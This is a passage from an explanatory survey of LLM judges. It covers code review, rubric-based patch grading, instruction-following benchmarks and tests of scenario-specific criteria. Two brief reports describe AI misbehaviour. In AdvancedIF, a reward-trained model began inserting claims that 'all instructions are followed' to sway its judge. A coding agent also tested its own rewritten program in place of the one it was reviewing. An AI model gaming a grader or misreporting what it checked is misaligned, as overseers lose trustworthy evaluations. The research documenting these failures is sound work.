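In practice, a judge often has just one program and has to say whether it meets the request. It can make two kinds of mistake, accepting broken code or rejecting correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that the second was very common, and that it became more common when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models. These are the shares of supposedly correct programs that the judges rejected:

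| | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, five models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, same programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, after checking the labels with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, after further corrections | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Newer models account for some of the fall from the first row to the second, though the settings changed too. Much of the remaining fall comes from correcting the benchmark. One of its three test suites defined its checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. Farrag looked for inputs that would break the "correct" programs and found that 79 that had passed the first check were defective. The judges had often been right to reject them. The 3.7% and 5.9% may be slightly too low because the search concentrated on programs that a judge had rejected.

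With either prompt, the judges accepted only about 1% of the broken programs. Stronger models also rejected fewer correct programs. With the longer prompt and the labels from the first check, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. The programs were all short functions with a written specification, which is about the easiest case for a judge.

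Letting a judge run code doesn't help if it runs something other than the submitted program. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run code while it reviewed 300 short programs. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and tested only that. It accepted no broken programs, but it rejected 18% of the correct ones.

### Judging changes to real software

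A judge that is given only the changed lines may miss how the rest of the software depends on them. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore have an agent first explore the project and write a rubric for the specific problem. A second model then grades each proposed change, or patch, against that rubric without running the patch.

They used the rubric scores to choose one of 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem. With attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder, choosing at random solved 39.6% of the problems, and always choosing a correct attempt when there was one would have solved 65.6%. Choosing by rubric score solved 54.2%, compared with 50.2% for a judge without a rubric and 49.0% for tests written by an agent. The model mattered more for writing the rubric than for applying it. Choosing with rubrics written by the best models solved about 54%, compared with 43% to 45% for rubrics written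 by weaker ones. As the judge, GPT-5 did about equally well with low reasoning effort (54.2%) and high (55.0%), perhaps because a specific rubric leaves the judge with less to work out.

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) checked such scores against test results for 7,291 patches by 15 systems. When a passing and a failing patch for the same problem were paired at random, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time. Passing patches averaged 0.84 and failing ones 0.51.

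Despite the difference in averages, the scores of passing and failing patches overlapped a lot. About 18% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and about 8% of the passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one. The overlap was worst for the strongest system, where an evaluator would most want a clear answer. Its passing patches scored only 0.06 higher than its failing ones on average, compared with 0.48 for the weakest system, which suggests that a good coding model's failures look a lot like its successes.

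The judge clearly made some of the errors. It gave 0.943 to a patch for the astronomy library Astropy, although a badly indented line stopped the code from loading. Four patches to the web framework Django consisted of the same one-line change, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

### When should tests override the judge?

If a test checks something the user asked for, or that the program runs, failing it should override any judge's score. The Astropy patch is useless however many criteria it appears to meet. An automatic syntax check would have caught the error, and running one before the judge scores the code takes almost no time.

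The exception is a test that requires something the request never mentioned. One Django problem report describes a crash when a user enters an out-of-range year. Thirteen of the 15 systems handled it like any other invalid date, which seems reasonable, but the test requires the exact text "0-0-0". All 15 patches failed, including nine that the judge had given a perfect score. The likely reason for such cases, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, is that programmers write these tests to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. An earlier OpenAI audit, cited by Gerek and colleagues, found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified problems. When a test has this flaw, the evaluator should correct it, because overruling it for one patch would leave the others with the wrong grade.

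A judge is most useful when it finds a problem in code that passes the tests. In one of Raghavendra and colleagues' examples, the plotting library Matplotlib crashes when a user saves a figure that contains a smaller inset plot. A proposed patch stops the crash by treating the inset as a box of zero size. The patch passes the tests, but the saved figure no longer leaves the right space for the inset. The rubric required the inset to keep its position and size, so the judge caught the problem.

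Only some objections are this good. When tests passed but the rubric score was below 0.7, 54% of the objections were useful. The rest were not, often because the rubric required one particular way of fixing the bug. GPT-5 sorted the objections, so these figures also depend on a model's judgment. An evaluator can check an objection about behaviour by asking the judge for an input that makes the code fail, then running the code on that input. This would often work, since in 29 of 39 cases where Farrag confirmed a new defect in a "correct" program, a judge that rejected the program had already identified the defect.

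Running the code can't show whether objections to its readability, scope or explanation are right, so the judge's verdict has to be compared with those of human reviewers. Maintainers in METR's study rejected working code on such grounds, but METR did not test whether an LLM judge would reject the same changes.

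## How does a judge check the explicit constraints in an instruction?

A program can check some of the requirements in an ordinary writing request, much as a unit test checks code. Others need a judge. Suppose a landlord writes: "Email my tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Use fewer than 80 words, and list exactly three ways to prepare as bullet points. Keep it friendly and don't use the word 'unfortunately'. If you suggest storing water, say how much." A model responds with this:

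> Hi everyone,
>
> The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12 while we replace a valve. Before then, please:
>
> - fill a few bottles for drinking
> - finish any laundry
> - check that your taps are closed
>
> Thanks for your patience!

An evaluator can split the request into seven yes-or-no items:

| Item | Kind of constraint | Who can check it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it under 80 words? | Length | Program | Yes (40) |
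| Does it have exactly three bullet points? | Format | Program | Yes |
| Does it avoid "unfortunately"? | Content | Program | Yes |
| Does it give the day and the hours? | Content | Judge, since "nine until noon" is also right | Yes |
| Does every bullet say how to prepare? | Content | Judge | Yes |
| Is it friendly? | Tone | Judge | Yes |
| If it suggests storing water, does it say how much? | Condition | Judge | No |

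The last verdict is debatable. "A few bottles" is a rough amount, but it's too vague for a family of five to know how much water to store. If the email had not suggested storing water, the condition would not apply and the item would pass.

### IFEval and the case for program checks

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known set of program checks in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint that a short program can verify, such as a word limit, a required closing phrase or a ban on commas. They attached one to three constraints at random to each basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then edited the prompts by hand.

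Even constraints that a program can check have edge cases. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks can break an exact match. IFEval therefore also has a loose score. The program tries every combination of removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. An opening such as "Sure, here it is:" then doesn't cause a failure, but a response over the word limit can also pass once a line is removed. In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

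Program checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same verdict every time. They are also unaffected by a response's claims about itself, which can sway LLM judges. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model using a judge's verdicts as the reward. The model started adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge, so the team had to add an item that fails responses containing this kind of self-assessment.

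### Can nonsense pass?

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., Surge AI, 2026) argues that IFEval tests what is easy to verify instead of what users want. The paper points out that a model can write incoherent nonsense and still pass if it avoids commas and the letter "c".

One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, and requests the name, location and year in "less than 487 words". The program checks only the word limit, so "banana" would pass, as would the sample response, which names John Gamgee, London and 1876. Many users also seem unlikely to set a limit of 487 words.

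A model can become good at a small set of constraints without becoming good at following instructions in general. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which models tuned to IFEval-style constraints did poorly on unfamiliar ones. That research introduced IFBench (2025), a harder successor to IFEval with 58 types of constraint. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses both benchmarks.

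This is a good argument against relying on program checks alone, but it doesn't show that an LLM counts words better than a program. For the landlord's email, an evaluator can use a program for the first three items and a judge for the other four. An LLM grading with a checklist can also miss bad writing, as in the case of the dull eight-line poem about the moon.

### InFoBench and yes-or-no questions

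*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions that a person or an LLM answers about a response. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and then a two-sentence summary. Half the reviews must be positive, and each must start with "CUSTOMER" and a number. One of the eight questions for this instruction is whether every review is just one sentence long, and the answer is no if even one review has two sentences.

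The benchmark's score is the share of requirements met, which Qin and colleagues call the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio:

score = requirements met in all responses / requirements in all instructions

The landlord's email meets 6 of 7 requirements. If the model then meets 1 of 3 requirements in a second instruction, its score is (6 + 1) / (7 + 3) = 0.70. Averaging the share of requirements each response meets would give (0.86 + 0.33) / 2 ≈ 0.60. The formula gives a higher score here because it counts every requirement equally, so an instruction with more requirements has more influence.

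Splitting the instructions into yes-or-no questions helped people agree. Three experts graded responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. When Qin and colleagues used these grades to work out which of two models had done better, the experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.28 with the overall scores and 0.53 with the questions. Some of the gain may come from the order, since the experts already knew the responses when they reached the questions.

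GPT-4's answers matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. GPT-4 cost $19.40, while the experts cost an estimated $1,416. But splitting an instruction into questions doesn't make a vague requirement precise. For example, one of the easier instructions asks for a questionnaire to help guests write hotel reviews, and one of the questions for the judge is whether that questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people would struggle to agree on the answer.

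### How often do judges get a single item wrong?

In March 2026, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on individual items. They started with 20,685 items from six benchmarks, all written or checked by people, and had open models respond to the instructions. They then selected and labelled items in three rounds:

1. Four judges graded each response against its whole list of items: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team discarded every item on which they all agreed.
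2. The same judges graded the remaining items one at a time and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the item joined the easy subset, with their shared verdict as its label.
3. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons. If these two agreed, the item joined the hard subset. If not, the team discarded it.

This left 2,034 easy items and 1,452 hard ones. The judge is scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often it passes items that the response meets and how often it fails items that the response doesn't meet. Guessing gets 50%.

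| Judge | Easy subset | Hard subset | Part in the labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.41% | 55.97% | None |
| o3-mini | 87.17% | 70.24% | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.55% | 75.89% | None |
| GPT-5.1 | | 72.28% | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 83.04% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 55.65% | One of the four judges |
| GPT-4.1 | | 63.08% | One of the four judges |
| o3 | | 84.81% | Helped decide the hard labels |

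GPT-4o's accuracy on the hard subset is 55.97%, little better than guessing, which is worrying because many instruction-following benchmarks have used it as their judge. But the subset contains only items on which four judges disagreed twice, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate GPT-4o is on ordinary items.

The labelling also affects the ranking. On every hard item, at least one of the four judges has to be wrong, which lowers the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1. Helping to set the labels probably raised o3's score.

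The labels contain errors too. They matched human verdicts on 85% of 160 sampled items, and the method for labelling hard items did about as well on a separate set of disputed cases. A judge that was always right might therefore score only about 85% on the hard subset, which would leave Gemini 3 Pro little room to improve its score.

The best of the newer judges were about as accurate as human annotators on a test with human labels. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,458 items about long research reports and the step-by-step records of coding agents. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7% balanced accuracy, while human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the annotators averaged 90.5%. However, the test excluded subjective and ambiguous items,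 and a real instruction may contain many of them.

### One item at a time or the whole list?

An evaluator can put all seven items about the landlord's email into one prompt or make seven separate calls. Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches, with and without asking the judge to reason before its verdict. The figures are balanced accuracy on a sample of easy and hard items:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
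|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdict only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole list, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One item at a time, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One item at a time, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |

The way the team chose the items exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. Every item is in the benchmark because four judges, including GPT-4.1, disagreed about it while grading whole lists. On the easy subset, the labels are verdicts GPT-4.1 gave when it graded the items one at a time, so its 95.7% there, with reasoning, mostly reflects its consistency with its own earlier verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labelling, so its gain of 7.5 points is better evidence that separate calls help. However, on hard items about system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model, both judges did better with the whole list than with separate calls when they reasoned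 first.

Other tests suggest that how much accuracy drops when a judge grades a whole list depends on the judge and the material. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports lower accuracy in seven of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small judge, became more lenient, especially towards items in the first part of the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

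Peng and colleagues found that checking several items in one call had only small, mixed effects on accuracy for research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On the coding records, which averaged 49,000 tokens, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points. A strong judge can probably check a 40-word email in one call.

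Separate calls can even make grading worse, as they did when Pathak and colleagues' judge graded student programs. That judge gave too little partial credit, which can't happen with yes-or-no items because they don't allow partial credit.

The evidence on reasoning is less consistent than Pan and colleagues' table suggests. Zhang and colleagues got the highest accuracy in five of eight settings when the judge gave its verdict before explaining it. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then reach the wrong verdict because of it. This would explain why a verdict-first prompt can beat an explanation-first one, but not why it would beat a prompt that asks for no explanation.

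Separate calls with reasoning also bring different judges' scores closer together. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from one small model. With the whole list and no reasoning, GPT-4o gave the model 80% and GPT-5.1 gave it 55%. With separate calls and reasoning, the three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A 12-point gap could still change the order of models on a leaderboard if the evaluator switches judges.

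### Common mistakes

Peng and colleagues describe two main kinds of error. In "partial satisfaction", the judge accepts incomplete evidence, as it would by passing "a few bottles" as an amount of water. In "requirement expansion", it adds a demand the item doesn't make, for example by failing the three bullet points because they aren't full sentences.

Judges seem especially prone to the second error when they check conditions. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated a condition that did not apply as a requirement. A judge that does this could fail an email for not saying how much water to store, even if the email never suggested storing any. The evaluator can prevent that by writing the exception into the item: "Pass if the email does not suggest storing water."

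The best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made mostly different mistakes. The average overlap in their errors was only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. A vote among different judges might therefore correct many errors, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by the same judge. Repeated votes helped, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

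Pan and colleagues sorted their items into 13 types and found five on which most judges did worse than usual:

- staying within a topic
- following a format or structure
- meeting a general standard of quality
- completing a specified task
- keeping to a role, such as a painfully shy 11-year-old girl

Most of these items involve interpretation, but a program could check some of the format items. Quantities and the order of elements are often easy to check by program, yet GPT-4o was right about only 69% of the quantity items and 61% of the order items. Other format items, such as whether a text is a travelogue video script, still need a judge.

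### What the user meant but did not say

The email to the tenants has a flaw that none of the seven items covers. It refers to a valve the landlord never mentioned, an invented detail like the attached itinerary in the Thanksgiving email. The request doesn't rule out invented facts, but the landlord plainly didn't want any.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests such unstated requirements in conversations. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy. In his last message, he asks for dessert recipes to make for her but doesn't mention nuts. A human expert therefore wrote a question for the judge, asking whether any of the recipes contain nuts. The judge needs only the final response to answer it.

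With one such question per conversation, the judge agreed with human raters 94% of the time. When it received the whole conversation and general criteria for that type of test instead, it agreed only 37% of the time. The human raters failed about three-quarters of the responses, so failing every response would have produced about 75% agreement. The judge without the question must have passed most of the bad responses, probably because it missed the same details as the models it was grading.

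AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts with expert-written items, many of which check instructions from earlier in a conversation or from a system prompt. In one example, the user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, sorted by duration, with two trails from the previous answer replaced and the trail names in bold, italics and underline. The response meets six of the seven items but fails the other because its trail names are only bold. InFoBench's formula would give it 0.86, but AdvancedIF counts it as a failure because a response has to meet every item. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, 77.9%.

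This rule magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the items that a response meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect response to a prompt with ten items will fail 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). AdvancedIF's judge, o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.723 against human labels on single items. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 before He and colleagues trained it on human verdicts, and 0.728 afterward.

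Mehta and colleagues offer the ComplexConstraints benchmark as an alternative to program checks. It has 75 prompts and 1,559 expert-written items, some explicit and some implicit. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. An item based only on the words of the request might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. So before writing any items, the experts read several responses and write down what the user wants and why.

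In June 2026, the best model on ComplexConstraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every item on 40.4% of the prompts. A model can have a pass rate this low and still meet most individual items. For example, one that met each of 20 items 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 36% of prompts. Surge AI has a commercial interest in expert-written items. It also supplied the prompts and items for AdvancedIF, so the two benchmarks are not independent evidence for the approach.

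The experts also test each item on a judge before using it. They grade a response themselves and check that the judge's verdict matches theirs. Then they edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One item required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge counted the words "his heart" as alliteration. The judge's verdicts matched the expert's on both versions only after the item defined alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

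## Do scenario-specific criteria beat one generic rubric?

Giving a judge criteria written for poems doesn't necessarily make it grade poems better, even though they suit a poem better than criteria written for bug fixes. A strong judge may already check a poem for imagery and a factual answer for accuracy, and a weak one may miss the same faults even when the prompt lists them. Four studies compare more and less specific criteria on the same responses. Their results range from a large gain to a loss, partly because most of the studies changed more than the criteria.

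### What a fair comparison needs

To measure the effect of the criteria, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same, including the judge, the responses, the number of calls and any reference answer. The labels should also be independent of both sets of criteria, unlike in the tests of Themis, where human annotators used the judge's own criteria.

The added text needs a control too, because almost any change to a prompt can shift a judge's scores. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubric wording, the text of a rubric carried information that correlated with the judges' verdicts. For the request "Write a poem about autumn", a full test could use four versions of the prompt:

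| Version | Sentence added to the generic list | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | The starting point |
| Scenario | "Focus on imagery, originality and rhythm." | Whether suitable criteria help |
| Wrong scenario | "Focus on whether each step of the calculation is correct." | How much harm a misclassified instruction does |
| Neutral | "Read the whole response before you decide." | Whether any added sentence helps |

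If the neutral sentence raised accuracy as much as the scenario sentence, the criteria would deserve no credit.

The test also has to be large, because the gains are usually small. Suppose the scenario sentence corrects the judge's verdict on 7% of the examples and spoils it on 5%, for a net gain of 2 points. With *a* and *b* for these two shares and *n* for the number of examples, the uncertainty in the gain is:

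standard error = √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

With 200 examples, the standard error is 2.4 points, which is larger than the gain. With 1,753 examples, it is 0.8 points. Because a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, the evaluator would need roughly 1,150 examples for the interval to exclude zero. A trial on a few dozen prompts can reveal a severe failure but not an improvement of this size.

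### One added sentence per category

Lail and Markham come closest to a fair comparison. The sentence that they added to RewardBench 2's generic prompt depended on the category of the example:

| Category | Examples | What the added sentence tells the judge to focus on |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Correct facts, with no false or unsupported claims |
| Focus | 495 | A substantive answer that stays on topic |
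| Maths | 183 | Valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer |
| Precise instruction following | 159 | Every explicit constraint and formatting requirement |
| Safety | 441 | Appropriate refusal, with no dangerous information |

The researchers fixed the wording before collecting any results, so they couldn't pick the sentences that happened to work. The sentences raised GPT-5.4's accuracy as a judge from 71.7% to 74.7% with one call per response, and from 81.5% to 83.6% when eight scores per response were averaged. Both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. Each sentence adds only a few words to the prompt, so it costs almost nothing.

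The gain with one call has a less impressive explanation than better judgment. Lail and Markham count a tie for the top score as an error, and they report how often ties occurred. Subtracting the ties and the correct choices from 100% leaves the cases in which GPT-5.4 gave a wrong response the highest score outright:

| GPT-5.4 | Correct | Tied | Wrong outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt, one call | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
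| Added sentence, one call | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Generic prompt, eight calls | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Added sentence, eight calls | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

With one call, the sentence on balance turned ties into correct choices and left the share of outright mistakes unchanged. That is useful because an evaluator who has to pick the best of four responses can't do much with a tie, but the gain would have been smaller if the scoring had given partial credit for ties. With eight calls, most ties were already gone, and the sentence also reduced outright mistakes by 0.8 points.

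Lail and Markham describe the improvement similarly, as "noise control, not new judgment". The added sentence barely changed the random variation in each response's score (an average standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.32), but it separated the four responses slightly better.

### Where the 13.5 points came from

The paper's abstract reports that criteria and averaging together raised accuracy by up to 13.5 points, but this figure compares two different judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.3% with the generic prompt and one call, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reached 85.8% with the added sentence and eight calls.

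Haiku already scored 84.8% with eight calls and the generic prompt, so the sentence contributed only 1.0 of the 13.5 points. The other 12.5 come from averaging and the change of judge, which can't be separated because the paper gives no single-call score for Haiku. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, going from one call to eight added 9.8 points and the sentence then added 2.1, which suggests that averaging matters far more than the sentence.

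Averaging two calls with the generic prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 77.3%, compared with 74.7% for one call with the criteria sentence. A second call costs more than an added sentence, but an evaluator with a small budget should probably try both before writing a long set of scenario criteria.

### Gains and losses by category

The overall averages hide large differences between judges. This table shows how many points each judge gained or lost from the added sentence, with eight calls throughout:

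| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +2.4 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +3.6 |
| Focus | +1.0 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Maths | +4.3 | +4.4 | −13.7 | −0.6 |
| Precise instruction following | +4.1 | +0.9 | +6.7 | +3.7 |
| Safety | +1.1 | +2.1 | +3.9 | −0.4 |
| All categories | +2.1 | +2.3 | +0.7 | +1.0 |

Most of these changes are too small to trust on their own. The maths and constraint categories have fewer than 200 examples each, and their confidence intervals are typically 6 to 8 points either way. Factuality is the most convincing category because all four judges improved by a similar amount on 475 examples.

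Sonnet's accuracy on maths fell from 89.0% to 75.3%, about 25 more errors on 183 examples, when the prompt included an instruction to focus on valid reasoning and an accurate answer. That drop is hard to dismiss as noise. Accuracy also fell, from 75.3% to 68.1%, with one call instead of the average of several, but the single scores probably come from the same set of calls, so the two drops are probably not independent. Lail and Markham don't explain the result. The added instruction may have led Sonnet to make mistakes while checking the steps in its short explanation, or to give the same high score to several solutions that looked sound.

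The same sentence raised GPT-5.4's maths accuracy by 12.0 points with one call, the largest gain in the study. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a sensible criterion that worked with one judge will work with another.

If Sonnet had received the generic prompt for maths and the added sentence for everything else, its overall gain would have been about 2.1 points instead of 0.7. But choosing the better prompt for each category after seeing the results inflates the score, as it did with HREF.

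Telling a judge what to look for has limits, as the sentence on explicit constraints shows. With one call, GPT-5.4's accuracy in that category was 34.0% with the generic prompt and 32.1% with the sentence added, while random guessing would get 25%. Telling a judge to check every constraint doesn't help much if it has trouble noticing whether a response contains the letter u. Averaging eight calls raised accuracy to 44.7%, and adding the sentence then raised it to 48.8%.

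### How far the result carries over

One of Lail and Markham's experiments works as a rough control, although they did not test a neutral sentence or a sentence from the wrong category. They added a scored example to the prompt, consisting of another question, a response and its score. An example from a different category gives the judge little information about what matters for the current question. Adding one raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 72.4% with one call, and from 81.5% to 81.7% with eight. The criteria raised accuracy by 3.0 and 2.1 points, so added text in general probably explains only a small part of their effect.

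More text can also cancel the benefit. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy with eight calls was 79.2% when it received both the added sentence and a scored example, the same as when it received neither.

A more serious limitation is that the judge always received the right sentence, because RewardBench 2 comes with category labels. An evaluator grading ordinary requests would need a classifier to choose the sentence. At the error rate of Themis's classifier, about one instruction in 14 would get the wrong sentence, and nobody has measured how that would affect these judges.

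The sentences also describe what each category was built to test. In the constraint category, for example, a response counts as correct if it obeys the constraint, and the sentence is an instruction to check for that. But someone who asks an ordinary maths question may want a clear explanation as well as the right answer. The gain on such requests could well be smaller, and it was only 2 or 3 points for GPT-5.4 even when the sentences matched what the categories test.

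The study tested one wording of each sentence, on examples averaging only about 576 tokens. Both authors work for the company Composo AI, but the technique they recommend is free for anyone to copy.

### When criteria fit badly

Lail and Markham kept the generic list and added to it. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *The BIGGEN BENCH*, replaced it. Their benchmark has 765 prompts that test nine abilities, such as planning, using tools and working out what other people believe or feel. They compared judges' scores with human scores for about 3,200 responses, using three levels of criteria:

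- **Coarse:** the six qualities from MT-Bench.
- **Domain-specific:** criteria from FLASK, an earlier benchmark with 12 general criteria such as logical robustness and factuality, each with a description of all five score levels.
- **Instance-specific:** criteria for a single prompt. One of them asks whether the response predicts that Emma will persuade Max not to break a castle by citing his earlier experience.

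The instance-specific criteria produced the highest correlation with human scores for both judges tested. Surprisingly, the domain-specific criteria did worse than the coarse ones. With instance-specific criteria, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.623 and that of Prometheus-2-BGB, an open judge, was 0.577. GPT-4 Turbo scored below 0.577 with either coarse or domain-specific criteria.

FLASK, by contrast, found that its finer criteria matched human scores better than coarse ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how the two benchmarks were built. FLASK's team started with the criteria and matched them to suitable prompts. Kim and colleagues wrote their prompts first, to test particular abilities, so FLASK's criteria may not fit those prompts.

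FLASK's wording supports this explanation. Its factuality criterion reserves a 5 for responses fully supported by reliable evidence or citations, so a judge that followed it strictly could not give full marks to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. The question about Emma and Max mainly tests whether a response correctly works out what a character believes, but none of the seven FLASK criteria that the paper reprints covers this. The judge has to grade the answer on something else, such as common sense, much as Alibaba Cloud's judge graded a line of verse on its sources.

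A generic list is vaguer, which leaves the judge free to work out what matters. The coarse prompt here also included a reference answer, which helped the judge. WritingBench's domain criteria also did worse than a fixed set, even though experts wrote them for that benchmark.

The advantage of the instance-specific criteria is less certain than the failure of the domain-specific ones. To qualify as human graders, recruits needed scores on four trial prompts that correlated with GPT-4's at 0.6 or higher, and only 27 of 102 recruits went on to the main task. GPT-4 presumably gave its scores using the instance-specific criteria, so the screening favoured people who applied them as GPT-4 did. Prometheus-2-BGB had also been trained on 50,490 of GPT-4's judgments of responses to the same prompts. Neither problem obviously favours the coarse criteria over the domain-specific ones.

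### Naming a quality or describing it

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested how much detail about a criterion to include in a judge's prompt, using eight datasets and 34 criteria. The generic prompt contained only a request to rate the quality of the response from 1 to 5. A second prompt added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". The full rubric also defined the criterion and described all five scores.

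These are the correlations with human scores, averaged over the criteria:

| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo got nearly all its benefit from the name alone. The two smallest judges, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained the most from the full description, while Phi-3 did worse with it. The rubrics came from the human annotators' guidelines, which should have favoured the full version, so its small effect on the stronger judges is more surprising.

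Annotators scored one quality at a time, such as coherence or surprise, while a judge given the generic prompt scored quality in general. Naming the criterion helped, as one would expect, because the judge was then scoring the same quality as the annotators. But the gain was surprisingly small, which suggests that people and judges often give similar scores for different qualities of the same text.

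The averages also combine very different kinds of material:

| Dataset | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheNextChapter, stories | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| Hanna, stories | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 |
| Roscoe, step-by-step reasoning | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| FLASK, knowledge and problem solving | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| SummEval, news summaries | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
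| TopicalChat, conversations | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |

The full rubric helped most with stories and reasoning, and made almost no difference to news summaries and conversations. A description can matter when a criterion's name is ambiguous. A judge might take "logicality" to mean a valid argument, but for the stories in TheNextChapter it means how far events obey common sense, on a scale from a story full of absurdities to one with none. "Fluency" is clear without a description, and its correlation stayed between 0.310 and 0.314 in all three versions.

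A full rubric can also make a judge worse at scoring an unusual criterion. For insightfulness, the correlation rose from 0.327 to 0.444 when the prompt named the criterion, then fell to 0.339 when FLASK's description was added. The description may have caused the drop because it defines insight largely as originality, and a useful insight need not be original.

For some criteria, the judge's ability mattered much more than the prompt. On logical correctness, GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. The weaker judges mostly gave high marks to wrong solutions.

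Murugadoss and colleagues also graded the responses without any prompt, using only each response's perplexity under the judge model. On the news summaries, these scores had a correlation of 0.408 with human ratings, higher than with any of the three prompts. A score can evidently track human ratings without using any criteria, so a good correlation doesn't prove that a judge is applying the criteria in its prompt.

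More recent work suggests that the kind of detail in a rubric matters. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) tested changes to rubrics for essays and instruction following. Representative examples and background information raised LLM judges' agreement with people, but more complex criteria tended to lower it.

Detailed criteria may also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. On TopicalChat, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed criteria made scores much more stable when the prompt's wording changed, but Murugadoss and colleagues found that they barely improved agreement with people on the same dataset. Consistency still matters because a judge whose scores change with the wording is hard to use.

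### The large gain of 2023

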